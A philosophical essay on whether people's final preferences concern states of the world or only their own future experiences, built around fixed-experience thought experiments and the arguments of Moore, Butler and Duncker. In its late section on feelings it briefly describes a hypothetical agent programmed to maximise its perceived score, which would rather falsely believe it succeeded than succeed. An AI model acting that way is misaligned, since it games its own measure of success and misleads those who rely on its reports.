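# Preferences about the future world and preferences about future experience

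## What a preference can be about

People facing a choice usually predict the outcome of each option and prefer some outcomes to others. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what such preferences can be about. Some hold that a person ultimately ranks only her own future experiences, such as pleasure, relief or pain. Others hold that she can also care, for its own sake, about how things turn out in the world, including things she will never feel or hear of.

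Take a mother whose son is seriously ill. She says that she wants him to be well, and nobody would ask her to be more exact. But she might want any of three things: that the boy is well, that she believes he is well, or that she feels reassured. Normally she gets all of them or none. He recovers, the doctor tells her, and the worry lifts. They can still come apart:

| What happens | Boy is well | She believes he is well | She feels reassured |
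|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment works and the doctor tells her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The treatment works, but a mistaken letter reports his death | Yes | No | No |
| The treatment fails and the hospital lies to her | No | Yes | Yes |
| The treatment works, she knows it, and she goes on worrying | Yes | Yes | No |
| The treatment fails, she knows it, and a drug takes the worry away | No | No | Yes |

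If she only wanted to feel reassured, she would have no reason to complain about the hospital's lie as long as she believed it. But if she wanted her son to be well, she would have good reason to complain, even though she would never learn of the lie.

A reader's comment on Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a post on the forum Less Wrong, presents the same separation as a choice. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he recovers but gives off a substance that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you spend your life convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumes that you would choose Pill A. Most readers will probably agree, though this is a guess and is not based on an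 experiment. Such a choice is a fixed-experience case, meaning that the option with the better outcome in the world does not give the chooser a better experience and may give a worse one.

### Preferences and their targets

A preference is a ranking of one possible outcome above another that guides choice and feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and an evaluation rather than a belief about the facts. If the mother prefers surgery to waiting, she does not also prefer waiting to surgery. Much of the philosophical literature concerns desires, which have a single object, but a desire can easily be restated as a preference. To desire that the boy be well is, roughly, to prefer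 outcomes in which he is well to otherwise identical outcomes in which he is ill.

This definition does not specify what the ranked outcomes must contain, but an earlier one in economics did. Before Irving Fisher (1892) and Vilfredo Pareto (1909) criticised the idea, economists largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they defined preference accordingly: a person prefers X to Y if and only if X gives her more pleasure. Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. Preference then became the basic notion. Because Pareto's objection was about measurement, it removed pleasure from the definition without showing that people ever want anything else.

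The target of a preference is what the preference is about, as opposed to what causes it. One way to find the target is to ask what would satisfy the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) does this with Nora, who wants tea. She might be satisfied by having a cup or only by drinking one, and she might need it soon or be satisfied with it on any day. If only drinking a cup soon would satisfy her, then that is what she wants. According to most theories, desires are always for states of affairs like this one, although a minority of philosophers hold that Nora simply desires tea, not a state of affairs involving it.

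Philosophers put a related point in terms of "direction of fit". A belief is like a statement, which the world makes true or false, while a desire is like an instruction, which a change in the world fulfils. Philosophers disagree about what this comparison literally amounts to, but it helps with the case of the mother. Suppose she wants her son to be well, and the hospital falsely tells her that he is. Her belief is then false and her desire is unfulfilled, both because he is not well. If she wanted only to feel reassured, the lie would fulfil her desire.

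Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, uses "target" differently, to mean the person for whose sake someone wants a thing, and uses "object" for the thing wanted. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the object is the same either way. The question of whose sake is separate, and it arises even when the thing is not wanted as a means to anything else. Someone may want a friend's child to survive for the child's sake, for the friend's, or for nobody's in particular.

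### Outcomes as whole histories

The target of a preference can lie in the agent's own experience or outside it. Her experience at a given time consists of her sensations, feelings and conscious thoughts. A world-state is how things are or will be, including how they came about and facts the agent never learns. The mother's relief is part of her experience, and so is her conscious thought that her son is out of danger. Her son's pain is part of his experience, so if she wants it to stop, she wants something beyond her own.

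Much of what people care about is how things come about, so a world-state should include more than how things stand at the end. A couple who want to bring up a child would not have what they want if a healthy, well-mannered twenty-year-old with a full set of false memories appeared tomorrow, even if he were indistinguishable that day from a son they had raised. A runner who wants to win a marathon does not want to get the medal by taking a taxi to the finish. Even Nora might object that she had not got what she wanted if a robber brought her the tea.

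Preferences also depend on what comes afterwards, even when the things ranked are bundles of goods, as economists commonly describe them. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A whole history, meaning everything that happens under an option from start to finish, includes both what led up to a moment and what followed from it. Histories also fit the assumption, made in most work on the logic of preference, that the alternatives exclude one another, since at most one of two different complete histories can happen.

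Nobody could write out a ranking of complete histories. People instead have preferences over features ("whatever else happens, let him live") and apply them to the few possibilities they can think of. Treating preferences as rankings of histories doesn't favour either side of the dispute, since someone who cares only about her own experiences can also care about their order. She may prefer an illness followed by a recovery to the same experiences in reverse order.

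None of these histories has happened when the agent chooses, so she relies on a model of the future, which represents what would happen under each option. The mother's model of the surgery includes both the boy, recovering with a scar, and herself, sleepless for a week and then relieved, and she can be wrong about either.

### Wanting something for its own sake

An instrumental preference is a preference for something as a means to something else, as when a mother wants surgery only because she thinks it will cure her son. A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake. A person can want the same thing in both ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. The fact that a person gains from an outcome therefore does not show that they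 wanted it for the gain, or only for the gain. The entry also recognises a third relation, in which one thing counts as an instance of another. Holding one's tongue at a noisy reveller, for example, may be a way of being civil rather than a means to civility.

Both sides of the dispute agree that people want things in the world instrumentally. Someone who ultimately cared only about her own comfort would still want a job, a working boiler and quite possibly a healthy child. The two sides disagree only about final preferences, meaning what people want for its own sake.

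On the experience-only view, every final preference is about the agent's own experiences. On the world-directed view, some final preferences are about states of the world beyond those experiences. If people have any final preferences, exactly one of these views is true. A mixed preference counts as world-directed. If the mother wants her son to be well and also wants to know that he is, the hospital's lie does not give her what she wants, because part of what she wants is about him.

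The two claims carry very different burdens of proof. *Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) describes a similar pair, in which egoists say that people are always ultimately motivated by self-interest, while their opponents say only that people sometimes have ultimately altruistic motives. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim about every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists several possible exceptions, including a parent who gives a child a good start in life for the child's sake, a soldier who accepts a painful death to save his comrades, and a walker who kicks a small stone just for the hell of it. It is hard to show that any of these is a clear exception, because someone can always propose that the person's real aim was a hidden pleasure. Such a proposal is not evidence, but the case stays open until someone rules it out.

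Examples of people chasing pleasure don't refute the world-directed view, because it allows that experiences matter too. Experiences are part of the world, so whether the mother will feel relief next month is a fact about the future like any other. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, goes further and suggests that most human preferences are about one's own brain being in one configuration rather than another. He still thinks he has a preference about the world outside his brain, because he wants to actually reduce suffering and would not settle for feeling that he had.

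Psychological hedonism, the theory that all final desires are for one's own pleasure or the avoidance of one's own pain, is the most familiar version of the experience-only view, but not the only possible one. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) retells a story about Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria. If he wanted the experience of thinking clearly for its own sake, he fits the experience-only view but is a difficult case for hedonism, at least in the ordinary sense of "pleasure". The world-directed view does not imply that people are kind. Like the walker with his stone, someone who wants fame after death, or an enemy's ruin whether or not news of it ever arrives, has a preference about the world.

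### Four questions that run together

People arguing about preferences often start with one question and end up answering another. The question of what a preference is about is psychological, and both views just stated are answers to it.

The cause of a preference is also psychological, but it is distinct from what the preference is about. The mother may want her son to be well because evolution shaped parents that way, or because of an anticipatory feeling, such as the dread she feels now when she thinks of losing him. The cause may also be an anticipated feeling, such as the grief she expects to feel next year. We can't tell from these causes alone what she wants. In its discussion of egoism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who would never have come to want to save others if saving them had not once been connected with his own welfare, but what he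 wants now may still be to save them.

The ethical question of what people ought to prefer is separate from the psychological question of what they do prefer. Jeremy Bentham gave both the same answer in the opening lines of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he claimed that pleasure and pain determine what people will do and also show what they should do. But a philosopher can accept the ethical claim and reject the psychological one, believing that only pleasure is worth wanting and that people keep wanting other things by mistake. Psychology has some bearing on the ethical question, since it would be pointless to urge people towards final preferences that no human being can have, but evidence about what people want cannot by itself show what they should want.

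Whether getting what she prefers benefits a person is also an ethical question, though about her welfare rather than her duties. Parfit imagines feeling a strong desire that a sick stranger should recover. The two never meet again, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it. He thinks it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better. That is no reason to doubt that he wanted it. Barrett likewise treats what someone wants, and for whose sake, as a matter of psychology, and what is good for a person as a matter of value. So one can consistently hold that people want a great deal beyond their own experiences and that nothing beyond those experiences makes their lives go better or worse.

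## The argument from the model of the future

The main argument for the world-directed view starts from what people do when they choose. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In choosing, an agent predicts what would happen under each option.
2. The prediction represents matters outside the agent's own later experience.
3. If those matters change while the predicted experience stays the same, the agent's ranking of the options changes.
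4. This is not because the agent treats those matters as means to her own experience, or as signs of it.
5. So some of her preferences are about predicted states of the world.

A sign, unlike a means, indicates something without helping to bring it about. A hiker who is glad to see a red sunset because it indicates a dry walk tomorrow treats the sunset as a sign.

Premises 1 and 2 are modest. People do many things without predicting anything, such as breathing or frowning, but the argument only requires that they sometimes predict. The mother deciding about surgery predicts how her son's body will heal, which she will not feel herself. Someone who holds the experience-only view can accept all this, because predicting the boy's recovery is a sensible way for the mother to predict her own relief.

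The disagreement starts at premise 3. Let (w, e) stand for an option, where e is everything the agent would experience from the moment of choosing onwards, and w is everything else that would happen. On the experience-only view, the agent's ranking of options depends on e alone, so she is indifferent between (w1, e) and (w2, e), however much w1 and w2 differ.

In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, the psychologist Karl Duncker (1941) credited Kant with the keenest modern statement of this indifference. Kant wrote that a man who wants money to spend does not mind whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand. Similarly, someone who cares only for enjoyment asks how much pleasure a thing will give and for how long, not where the pleasure comes from. According to the experience-only view, everyone chooses this way. A counterexample would be an agent who firmly prefers (w1, e) to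 (w2, e), or who chooses (w1, e1) over (w2, e2) even though e2 is the better experience. Fixed-experience cases are attempts to find such an agent.

If the agent really accepts that e is the same under both options, premise 4 is hard to deny. Her son's recovery cannot be a means to a better experience if she would have the same experience without it. Most objections to premise 4 therefore amount to claiming that e is not the same, or that the agent does not really accept that it is.

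### The sister on Mars

A commenter in an online discussion of utility functions devised a case in which a man's sister lives on Mars. Someone with complete control over the outcome makes the man pick one of two futures. In option A, his sister is well, but he can never have contact with her again. In option B, she dies, and a chatbot that feels nothing impersonates her in happy weekly chats. Either way, he will forget having chosen. The commenter said he would choose A himself, without hesitation.

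| Option | What happens | What he will believe | What he will experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | His sister is well on Mars but out of contact | He does not know how she is | Silence, and probably some worry |
| B | His sister dies and a chatbot impersonates her | She is well and enjoys talking to him | A cheerful conversation every week |

The case doesn't specify what he will believe in A. The table is based on the assumption that he has no news of her, which makes A unpleasant for him, so choosing it is stronger evidence of what he cares about.

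If all his final preferences were about his own experiences, only the last column would matter to him for its own sake. His beliefs would matter only through how they made him feel. B does better in the last column, because it gives him company every week for the rest of his life, while A gives him silence. So the experience-only view predicts that he will choose B.

Duncker describes a little girl who was crying because she could not go on a ride. She accepted a piece of candy and was happy again. The hedonist in his essay takes this as evidence that people often want the pleasure and will accept it from any source. The man is offered the chatbot as the girl was offered the candy, and he turns it down if he chooses A.

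As with the mother and the hospital's lie, the man's later belief in B is false, since he thinks his sister is well when she is dead. When he chooses A, he bases his choice on what her condition would be. He can judge that only from his present beliefs, but his present belief that B would kill her is different from the belief he would later have in B that she is alive, and he acts on the present one.

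A defender of an experience-only view that is not hedonist could reply that the man may like solitude, or prefer the experience of missing someone to the experience of chatting. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a lecture handout on moral psychology, describes a case where this reply doesn't work. Your only child moves to Australia and you never see him again. Either he lives and sends you postcards, or he dies and somebody arranges for identical postcards to keep arriving. Your experiences are the same in both futures, so anyone who ranks only experiences has to rate the two equally, whatever kind of experience she likes best.

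An exact tie is a problem because an indifferent person still has to pick something, and she may pick the living child because she loses nothing by it. The sister case avoids this problem because the man loses his weekly chats if he chooses A. The same handout puts numbers on a sacrifice of this kind. One partner gives you great experiences, at a rate of 100, but cheats on you without your ever suspecting it. Another gives you experiences at a rate of 80 and never cheats. If you choose the faithful partner, you give up 20 points of experience to avoid cheating that you would never have noticed.

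One critic of the sister case complained that the commenter had not considered whether his sister would rather die than be stuck on Mars, which suggested to the critic that he cared about feeling altruistic and not about her. The commenter answered that he had assumed her life there would be worth living, and that he would choose differently if it were not. He also offered a version in which he is on Mars and she stays on Earth. His answer helps the argument because, if his choice depends on how her life would go, it depends on something he will never observe.

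### The discovery pill

The outside matter in a fixed-experience case can be something other than another person's welfare. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls talking to the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take one.

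The scientist is choosing between a real discovery, with the joy it brings, and a pill that gives him at least as much joy without the discovery. Premises 1 to 3 fit easily. Premise 4 needs more care, because discoveries are useful. They bring recognition and lead to further discoveries, and a scientist who gives up research for a pill may be miserable when the supply runs out. To rule out these reasons for preferring the discovery, the pill has to provide at least as much enjoyment over his whole life as the research would have.

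The pill also has to make a scientist falsely believe that she has made a discovery, much as the chatbot convinces the man that his sister is alive. Part of her joy is the thought that she has found something out. If she took the pill and then looked for her discovery, she would find nothing, and the joy might disappear.

In a second case, Yudkowsky says he would not enter a holodeck, a simulated world in which mindless imitations replace the people one loves, even if he could take a pill to forget that he was in one. The pill matters because it removes the discomfort of knowing. He would also care whether people got where they are by their own efforts or because a hidden puppet master had arranged it, even if they never found out.

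But he also does not value things that have no connection to anyone's experience. He says he would not value art that no one ever saw, such as beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a closed room. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences in some way. A discovery has its full value for him only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it.

A mixed preference like this is still world-directed. A fair test of whether a scientist cares about discovery for its own sake leaves the joy in place and takes away the discovery. If she objects, the joy was not all she wanted. Taking away all the joy and asking whether she still wants the discovery can mislead, because she might say no even if she had wanted more than the joy.

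Yudkowsky asks whether people should care about anything besides happiness, which is an ethical question. His refusals bear on the psychological question because in them he is reporting what he would choose. But he is one man responding to imaginary offers while arguing for a conclusion he already held, so his refusals can illustrate the argument but do little to establish how common such preferences are.

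### The atheist and the dictator

Duncker sets out a debate between a hedonist and someone he calls a "hormist", who believes that pleasure comes from succeeding at something one was already striving for. One of the hormist's examples is an atheist who shoots a dictator to save his nation, certain that he will die and expecting no reward afterwards. Duncker names no actual assassin, but he accepts the example, along with the hedonist's factual points, as part of the evidence that a theory of motivation must explain.

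If the atheist shoots, he expects his nation to be free and himself to feel nothing afterwards. If he does not shoot, the dictator stays in power and the atheist lives on. On the experience-only view, he should shoot only if he expects the rest of his life to be worse than no experience at all. His life might be that bad under a cruel enough dictator, and then his choice to shoot would be consistent with the view. To test premise 4, we should give him an alternative that he would enjoy, such as a visa and a comfortable life abroad.

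He might still expect to feel guilty in exile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar reply about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others. Perhaps he did it to escape the years of guilt he would have felt if he had held back. This could be true of some soldiers. To test whether it is true of the atheist, suppose he can also take a drug that makes him forget his country's troubles for good. If he only wanted to avoid guilt, he could take the visa and the drug and stay alive. If he turns them down and shoots, the wish to avoid guilt is a poor explanation of his choice.

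Duncker's observations about hunger support this way of testing. A hungry person can ease the pangs by tightening his belt, but that does not satisfy his appetite for food. The two desires differ because different things satisfy them. Duncker makes the same point about a newcomer at a party who cannot get the others to include him. Eventually the exclusion hurts so much that he withdraws. By then he wants relief, and giving up his desire to join in is a way of getting it. So people do sometimes choose relief over what they first wanted, and the atheist could try to do the same by learning not to care about his country. The question is whether he would accept that as a substitute.

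The example is also hard to reconcile with Duncker's own account of desire. He says that someone who desires something imagines herself in a situation that does not yet exist and feels drawn to be in it. The atheist may well imagine himself in the cheering crowd on the day his country becomes free. But he predicts that he will be dead by then, so he can't be acting in the expectation of being there.

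### Are the cases too artificial?

Few people have had to choose between a silent sister and a cheerful chatbot posing as her, so people's guesses about what they would do may be unreliable. A more specific worry about premise 3 is that the man may not fully believe what the case stipulates, that his experience under B will be pleasant for the rest of his life. He can agree to suppose this and still half-expect the chatbot to break down or somebody to tell him the truth. If he does, he prefers A partly because he expects B to end in grief.

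Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, objects to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates a whole life. She argues that intuitions do not always respond to what we are told to assume, so the case has to include concrete details that would make practical, pleasure-based reasons for refusing irrelevant, rather than just declare them irrelevant. With those details, people may feel less negative about the machine. The *Altruism and hedonism* handout suggests that we may have learned to be wary of anything like the machine because everyday shortcuts to pleasure, such as drugs and cake, stop working after a while.

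Part of the sister case is no longer far-fetched. CGTN (2026) reported on an elderly mother in Shandong who answered a daily video call from an AI copy of her only son and worried about whether he was eating and sleeping properly. He had died in a car accident more than a year before. Alice Yan reported in the South China Morning Post that his family had hired a team to make the copy. According to Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI*, one developer's clients typically want to hide a relative's death or imprisonment from old or young family members who are unlikely to suspect an avatar. One client said his grandmother had noticed nothing wrong.

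These families show that a deception like option B can last, but not that anyone prefers B to A. The son was already dead when the family hired the team, so nobody could choose to have him alive and silent, and the mother did not choose at all. If she had said beforehand that she would want such calls if he died, she would have been preferring comfort to grief given that he was dead, which someone with strong preferences about the world can also do. The handout has a similar case about a person with a terminal disease. Either she never learns of it and dies in her sleep some weeks later, or she learns of it and spends those weeks in fear. She dies either way, so if she prefers not to know, she gives up very little that she wants for the world.

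The technology allows a less exotic version of the sister case. A man's sister has given evidence against a gang. If he signs a form, the police will move her abroad under a new name and he will never hear from her again. If he refuses, the gang will kill her, and a company will supply him with fake weekly video calls from her. The company has done this for hundreds of families over many years, and none of the people it deceived has ever found out. He makes his decision under a sedative that keeps him from forming memories.

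This version leaves out Mars, and the company's record gives the man a reason to believe that the calls will last. If people were much more willing to choose the calls in this version, that would suggest that distrust had driven many of the answers to the original. If they still chose to save the sister, it would be hard to keep attributing the original answers to the strangeness of the case. Redesigning the case can answer the complaint that it is artificial, but a survey is needed to find out whether people's preferences stay the same.

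### A moment of relief

The man about to choose B has to think about his sister's death, which is horrible. If he chooses A, the horror stops. He will forget all this afterwards, but he will still have felt the relief, and perhaps he chose A to get it. In the earlier notation, e begins at the moment of choosing, and its first few minutes are worse under B.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defended a reply of this type on behalf of psychological hedonism, though they were not hedonists. Lemos (2004) explains in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine* that they thought none of the traditional philosophical arguments against hedonism was any good, and offered their own evolutionary argument instead. According to the handout, they rejected the suggestion that people refuse the experience machine because of the pain they would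 feel between deciding to plug in and being plugged in. They thought the hedonist had a better explanation in the pain of deliberating, since the idea of giving up one's real life is itself painful.

If the man lives for another forty years, B gives him about 2,080 pleasant weekly chats. If he ranks options by adding up the pleasure and pain in the rest of his life, he would choose A for the relief only if a few minutes of horror outweighed all those chats and the worry he would feel under A. We can shorten the horror by having him forget sooner. If he still chooses A when he has only a few seconds to feel relieved, he is probably not choosing by adding up pleasure and pain.

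The hedonist can say instead that people choose whatever feels better at the moment of choice. The handout objects that hedonism then applies only to the present moment. On this view, people would seem unable to resist immediate gratification, yet they regularly put up with unpleasant things for the sake of later satisfaction. Sober and Wilson still concluded that the experience machine does not refute hedonism. The handout grants that this is technically right but holds that hedonism has to give up a great deal to avoid refutation.

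It also helps if, before choosing, the man is offered a tranquilliser that removes the horror. If he wants good experiences, in the present or over his whole life, his best option is to take it and pick B, because he then gets calm now and the chats later. If he wants his sister to live, he will refuse the tranquilliser, or take it and still choose A.

A determined hedonist will reply that the man also finds it horrible to think of tranquillising himself so that he can let her die, and that he refuses in order to escape that horror. The same reply will work against any further offer, because decisions always take some time and usually feel like something. Redesigning the case can therefore rule out the claim that the man is maximising pleasure over his life, but not the claim that he only evaluates a present feeling. To settle that, we need evidence about how feelings and choices are connected,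 including what people choose when they feel very little.

Even if the man feels relieved, relief need not have been his reason. Similarly, a father may sleep better when his child does well, but that need not be why he wants the child to do well.

### Old habits

The last objection is that people value things outside their experience only because those things used to bring them pleasure. In the handout's example, you may want cake now with no thought of pleasure, but a hedonist can still say that you want it because you once enjoyed eating cake. The hedonist can say the same about the man and his sister. He came to want her to be well because she was presumably good company for years, and he still wants it now that he will never see her again.

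This can mean two things. It may mean that, as a result of those years, he now wants her to be well for its own sake. In that case premise 4 is true and the objection fails, because a preference that began as a means to pleasure can become a final one. Or it may mean that he no longer has any reason, by his own standards, to favour her survival, and chooses A out of habit, as someone might flip a light switch during a power cut. That would undermine premise 4. The person at the switch does not want it to be down, and she stops once she remembers the power cut.

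Changing the example helps only up to a point. We can replace the sister with strangers in a country that the man has never visited and that has never given him any pleasure. If he would still give up something to save them, a habit of enjoying their company can't explain it. But he may have learned to enjoy helping people he knew and then extended the habit to everyone else. The hedonist, though, has to explain where the first desires came from. Before you had ever tasted cake, no memory of its pleasure could make you want it. As the handout notes, you may have come across one, copied somebody else or inherited a taste for such food, and the hedonist would have to show that each of these also depended on pleasure.

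We could tell a final preference from a leftover habit only by seeing what happens over time. A habit should weaken once the person fully accepts that it no longer brings pleasure, and it should be slow to respond to new facts. If he has a preference for his sister's welfare, it should persist, and his choices should change as soon as he learns something new about how she is doing. The commenter who devised the case said he would choose differently if her life on Mars were worse than death. We would expect this from somebody who cares about her welfare, though he was only predicting his own choice.

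## Feelings that cause a preference and feelings it is about

A hedonist might say that the man saves his sister to escape a moment of horror. P. J. Eby, who criticised the sister case in the online discussion where it appeared, explained every choice this way. He argued that you can picture a future in which your sister lives, but what you evaluate "is not that reality, but your own reaction to that reality". He concluded that people have preferences only about experiences and the emotional labels they attach to them.

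The man can only imagine his sister alive or dead, and one thought feels much worse than the other. Even if this difference in feeling tips him towards option A, it doesn't follow that he was choosing between feelings, unless whatever moves a person to choose is also what he is choosing. The commenter who devised the case agreed that his feelings generally determine what he does, but he described his reaction as his way of evaluating the imagined future, not as the thing he was evaluating.

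A teacher marking an essay is in a similar position. She has only her impression to go on, and she gives the essay a high mark because it impressed her, but the mark is for the essay. If she were marking her impressions, drinking a glass of wine first to make herself easier to impress would be as good a way of improving the class's work as teaching them to write.

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a post on Less Wrong, describes two ways to program an agent that scores possible results. In the first, the agent picks the action that will lead it to perceive the highest score afterwards, so it would rather believe falsely that it had succeeded than succeed. In the second, the agent picks the action whose predicted results score highest under its present scoring rule. The second agent evaluates results internally and in the present, as Eby says people do, but it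 doesn't choose for the sake of anything it will perceive. Although the design doesn't show that people work this way, it shows that Eby's conclusion needs more support than the fact that people evaluate the future by reacting to it now.

### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) blamed the popularity of psychological hedonism mainly on people confusing the claim that pleasure always helps to cause desire with the claim that pleasure is always what we desire. He was ready to accept the first claim, though he would not vouch for it. Someone who says she wants a thing "because there is pleasure in it" could mean either claim, so people can easily take evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

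In Moore's example, the idea of drinking a glass of port pleases him before he drinks it. This pleasure helps to produce the beginnings of action that we call desire. So he wants the port because of a pleasure he already has. According to the rival theory, he wants only the pleasure he expects from drinking it. Moore borrows a phrase from F. H. Bradley's *Ethical Studies* to say that hedonists confuse "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure". When a thought is merely pleasant, the person desires whatever the thought is about.

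The mother can have both kinds of thought. She may picture her son running around the garden next summer, which is a pleasant thought about him that cheers her up. She may also picture herself sleeping through the night for the first time in months, which is the thought of a pleasure. Either might move her to agree to the surgery, but she is looking forward to a feeling of her own only in the second case.

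Moore feels the pleasure of thinking about port before he wants anything, and he asks how he could be seeking something he already has. This timing also makes it difficult for the pleasure of a thought to be what Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, calls the "actual ultimate end" of an action.

This goes slightly too far, because people sometimes have preferences about feelings they already have. Someone lying in a warm bath wants the warmth to last, and someone with toothache wants the pain to stop. Duncker treats the wish to escape a present feeling as a separate type of desire. So the man might want to be rid of his horror. Moore's distinction doesn't rule that out, but it means the hedonist has to show it rather than infer it from the horror's effect on his choice.

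### Port or wormwood

Moore also argued that the pleasure he expects cannot be all he wants. If he desired only the pleasure, his desire would not direct him to the port, and might just as well lead him to drink wormwood, a bitter herb. Since it does lead him to the port, he says, the port must be part of what he desires.

The hedonist can reasonably reply that Moore could want only pleasure and still reach for the port, because he believes that port will give him pleasure and wormwood will not. Similarly, a traveller who only wants to reach the station takes the left-hand road because she believes it goes there, and she need not want that road for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism gives a general version of the reply, in which people want port, fame or a friend's happiness only because they think these will bring them pleasure.

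So the wormwood argument fails as an argument about final preferences. The explanation has to mention the port, but it can do so through the drinker's beliefs about what will bring him pleasure. Moore also observed that people often pursue something without being conscious of expecting any pleasure. That is true, but a driver who brakes at a red light may not be conscious of wanting to avoid a crash either. The hedonist can say that the expectation is there in the background, but he then needs evidence for it, since by his own account the person may not notice it.

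Duncker gives a better reason to doubt that the drinker wants only pleasure. He distinguishes the wine, the drinking and the taste. The wine and the drinking are plainly means to the taste, but he denies that the taste is a means to the pleasure in the way that Kant's mountain is a source of gold. A miner can carry the gold away and forget the mountain, but nobody can concentrate on a wine's pleasantness and ignore its flavour, since pleasantness, he thinks, is always the pleasantness of something.

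If Duncker is right, a drinker who wants the pleasure of port also wants its taste, and strict hedonism is too simple. But a taste is also an experience, so someone who holds a broader experience-only view can accept everything Duncker says about wine. Port is also an unlikely example of a preference about the world, because Moore would have little reason to insist on real port if a pill perfectly reproduced the taste and the glow.

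### Pleasures that depend on a desire

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, pointed out in sermons published in 1729 that people desire esteem, love and knowledge. David Hume later added fame, power, vengeance and the happiness of other people. Butler argued from the pleasure people get when they satisfy such desires. A chess player who wants experts to admire her play is delighted to hear that they do, but a player who did not care would be unmoved. The delight therefore presupposes a desire for something other than delight, so people cannot desire only pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* calls this argument "Butler's stone" and reports that many people have taken it to refute psychological hedonism.

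Some pleasures don't depend on a desire in this way. A child who tastes honey for the first time likes it without ever having wanted it. In *The Hedonic Good*, the philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguishes between pleasant sensations (such as the taste of a good apple), the enjoyment of doing things one is keen on, and the satisfaction of getting what one wanted. He says that people can feel this satisfaction whether or not what they wanted gives them any pleasure. But Butler needs only some pleasures to depend on other desires, and the chess player's delight seems to do so.

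Sober and Wilson objected that the argument shows only the order of events. The player wants admiration, gets it, and then feels delighted, but she could still have wanted the admiration as a means to the delight. Similarly, the mother is relieved when the surgeon agrees to operate, and she would not have been if she had not wanted the operation. Yet she wanted it only as a means to curing her son. A desire can come before a pleasure, and be necessary for it, without being a desire for something for its own sake.

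A defender of Butler could argue further that if admiration pleases the player only because she wants it, it gave her no pleasure before she wanted it. It is then unclear how she could have started to want it for the pleasure.

Duncker's examples show that people can get around this. He knew a boy who would stick one leg out of bed on a cold night because he liked feeling it warm up again. Gourmets work up an appetite to enjoy satisfying it. A game would be no fun if the players didn't care about winning, so they make themselves care, perhaps for the sake of the fun. In all three cases the pleasure depends on a need or desire, which the person creates to get the pleasure.

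Butler's argument refutes the claim that pleasure is the object of every desire, since people clearly desire esteem and knowledge. It does not refute the hedonist who says that people desire these things only as means to pleasure. But even if a boy can chill his leg for the pleasure of warming it, it doesn't follow that a mother could come to love her son for the pleasure of seeing him happy.

### What each side gets right

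Hedonists who can answer Moore's and Butler's objections still need an argument for their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the argument that pleasure sometimes motivates people, that we can describe every other case in the same way, and that a single explanation is better than several. But we can also describe every action as an attempt to survive or to improve oneself, and each of those explanations would be just as unified. Another argument is that "motivated" means something like "aiming at the most pleasure". The word doesn't mean that, and if it did, opponents could use different words to ask the same question about what moves people.

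The hedonist in Duncker's debate makes a stronger case because he relies on examples. He argues that we never seem to want something that looks neutral or unpleasant in every respect. A person who has been deeply depressed for some time is likely to say that nothing gives him pleasure any more. In an example from Butler himself, someone does laborious work for a great reward without knowing what the reward will be. He cannot want that particular reward, so he seems to want just something nice.

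His opponent also gives examples. A mother does not suffer for her children in order to enjoy them. The writer of a series of Portuguese love letters tells her lover that she would rather be miserable loving him than never have seen him, and she does not mean that she would accept some misery in return for a greater pleasure.

Duncker accepts both sets of observations. He thinks the dispute has lasted so long partly because each side had its own examples in mind. In his view, cases range from those that suit the hedonist to those that suit his opponent, and a good way to place a case is to ask whether someone could cultivate the source of the pleasure in order to enjoy it. The gourmet can do this by working up an appetite. The food and its flavour are available to him whether or not he is hungry, so he must be working up the appetite for the pleasantness, which is the only thing that depends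 on it. Duncker regards this as a clear case of pursuing pleasure itself.

Music comes somewhere in the middle. A listener who gets nothing from a symphony may try to enjoy it by understanding it better. He wants a richer experience, not just a more pleasant one. Love for a child, or devotion to a cause, belongs at the far end. The pleasure of seeing the child happy comes from caring about the child, and according to Duncker, anyone who tried to care for the sake of that pleasure would damage both the caring and the pleasure.

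Some cases seem to count against this. Lonely people sometimes long for someone to love, and they may get a dog for company and grow devoted to it. Duncker says that someone with this longing wants to be in a certain situation, not merely to have a pleasant experience. Even if someone got a dog for the pleasure of loving it, she may since have come to care about the dog itself, as the man may have come to care about his sister.

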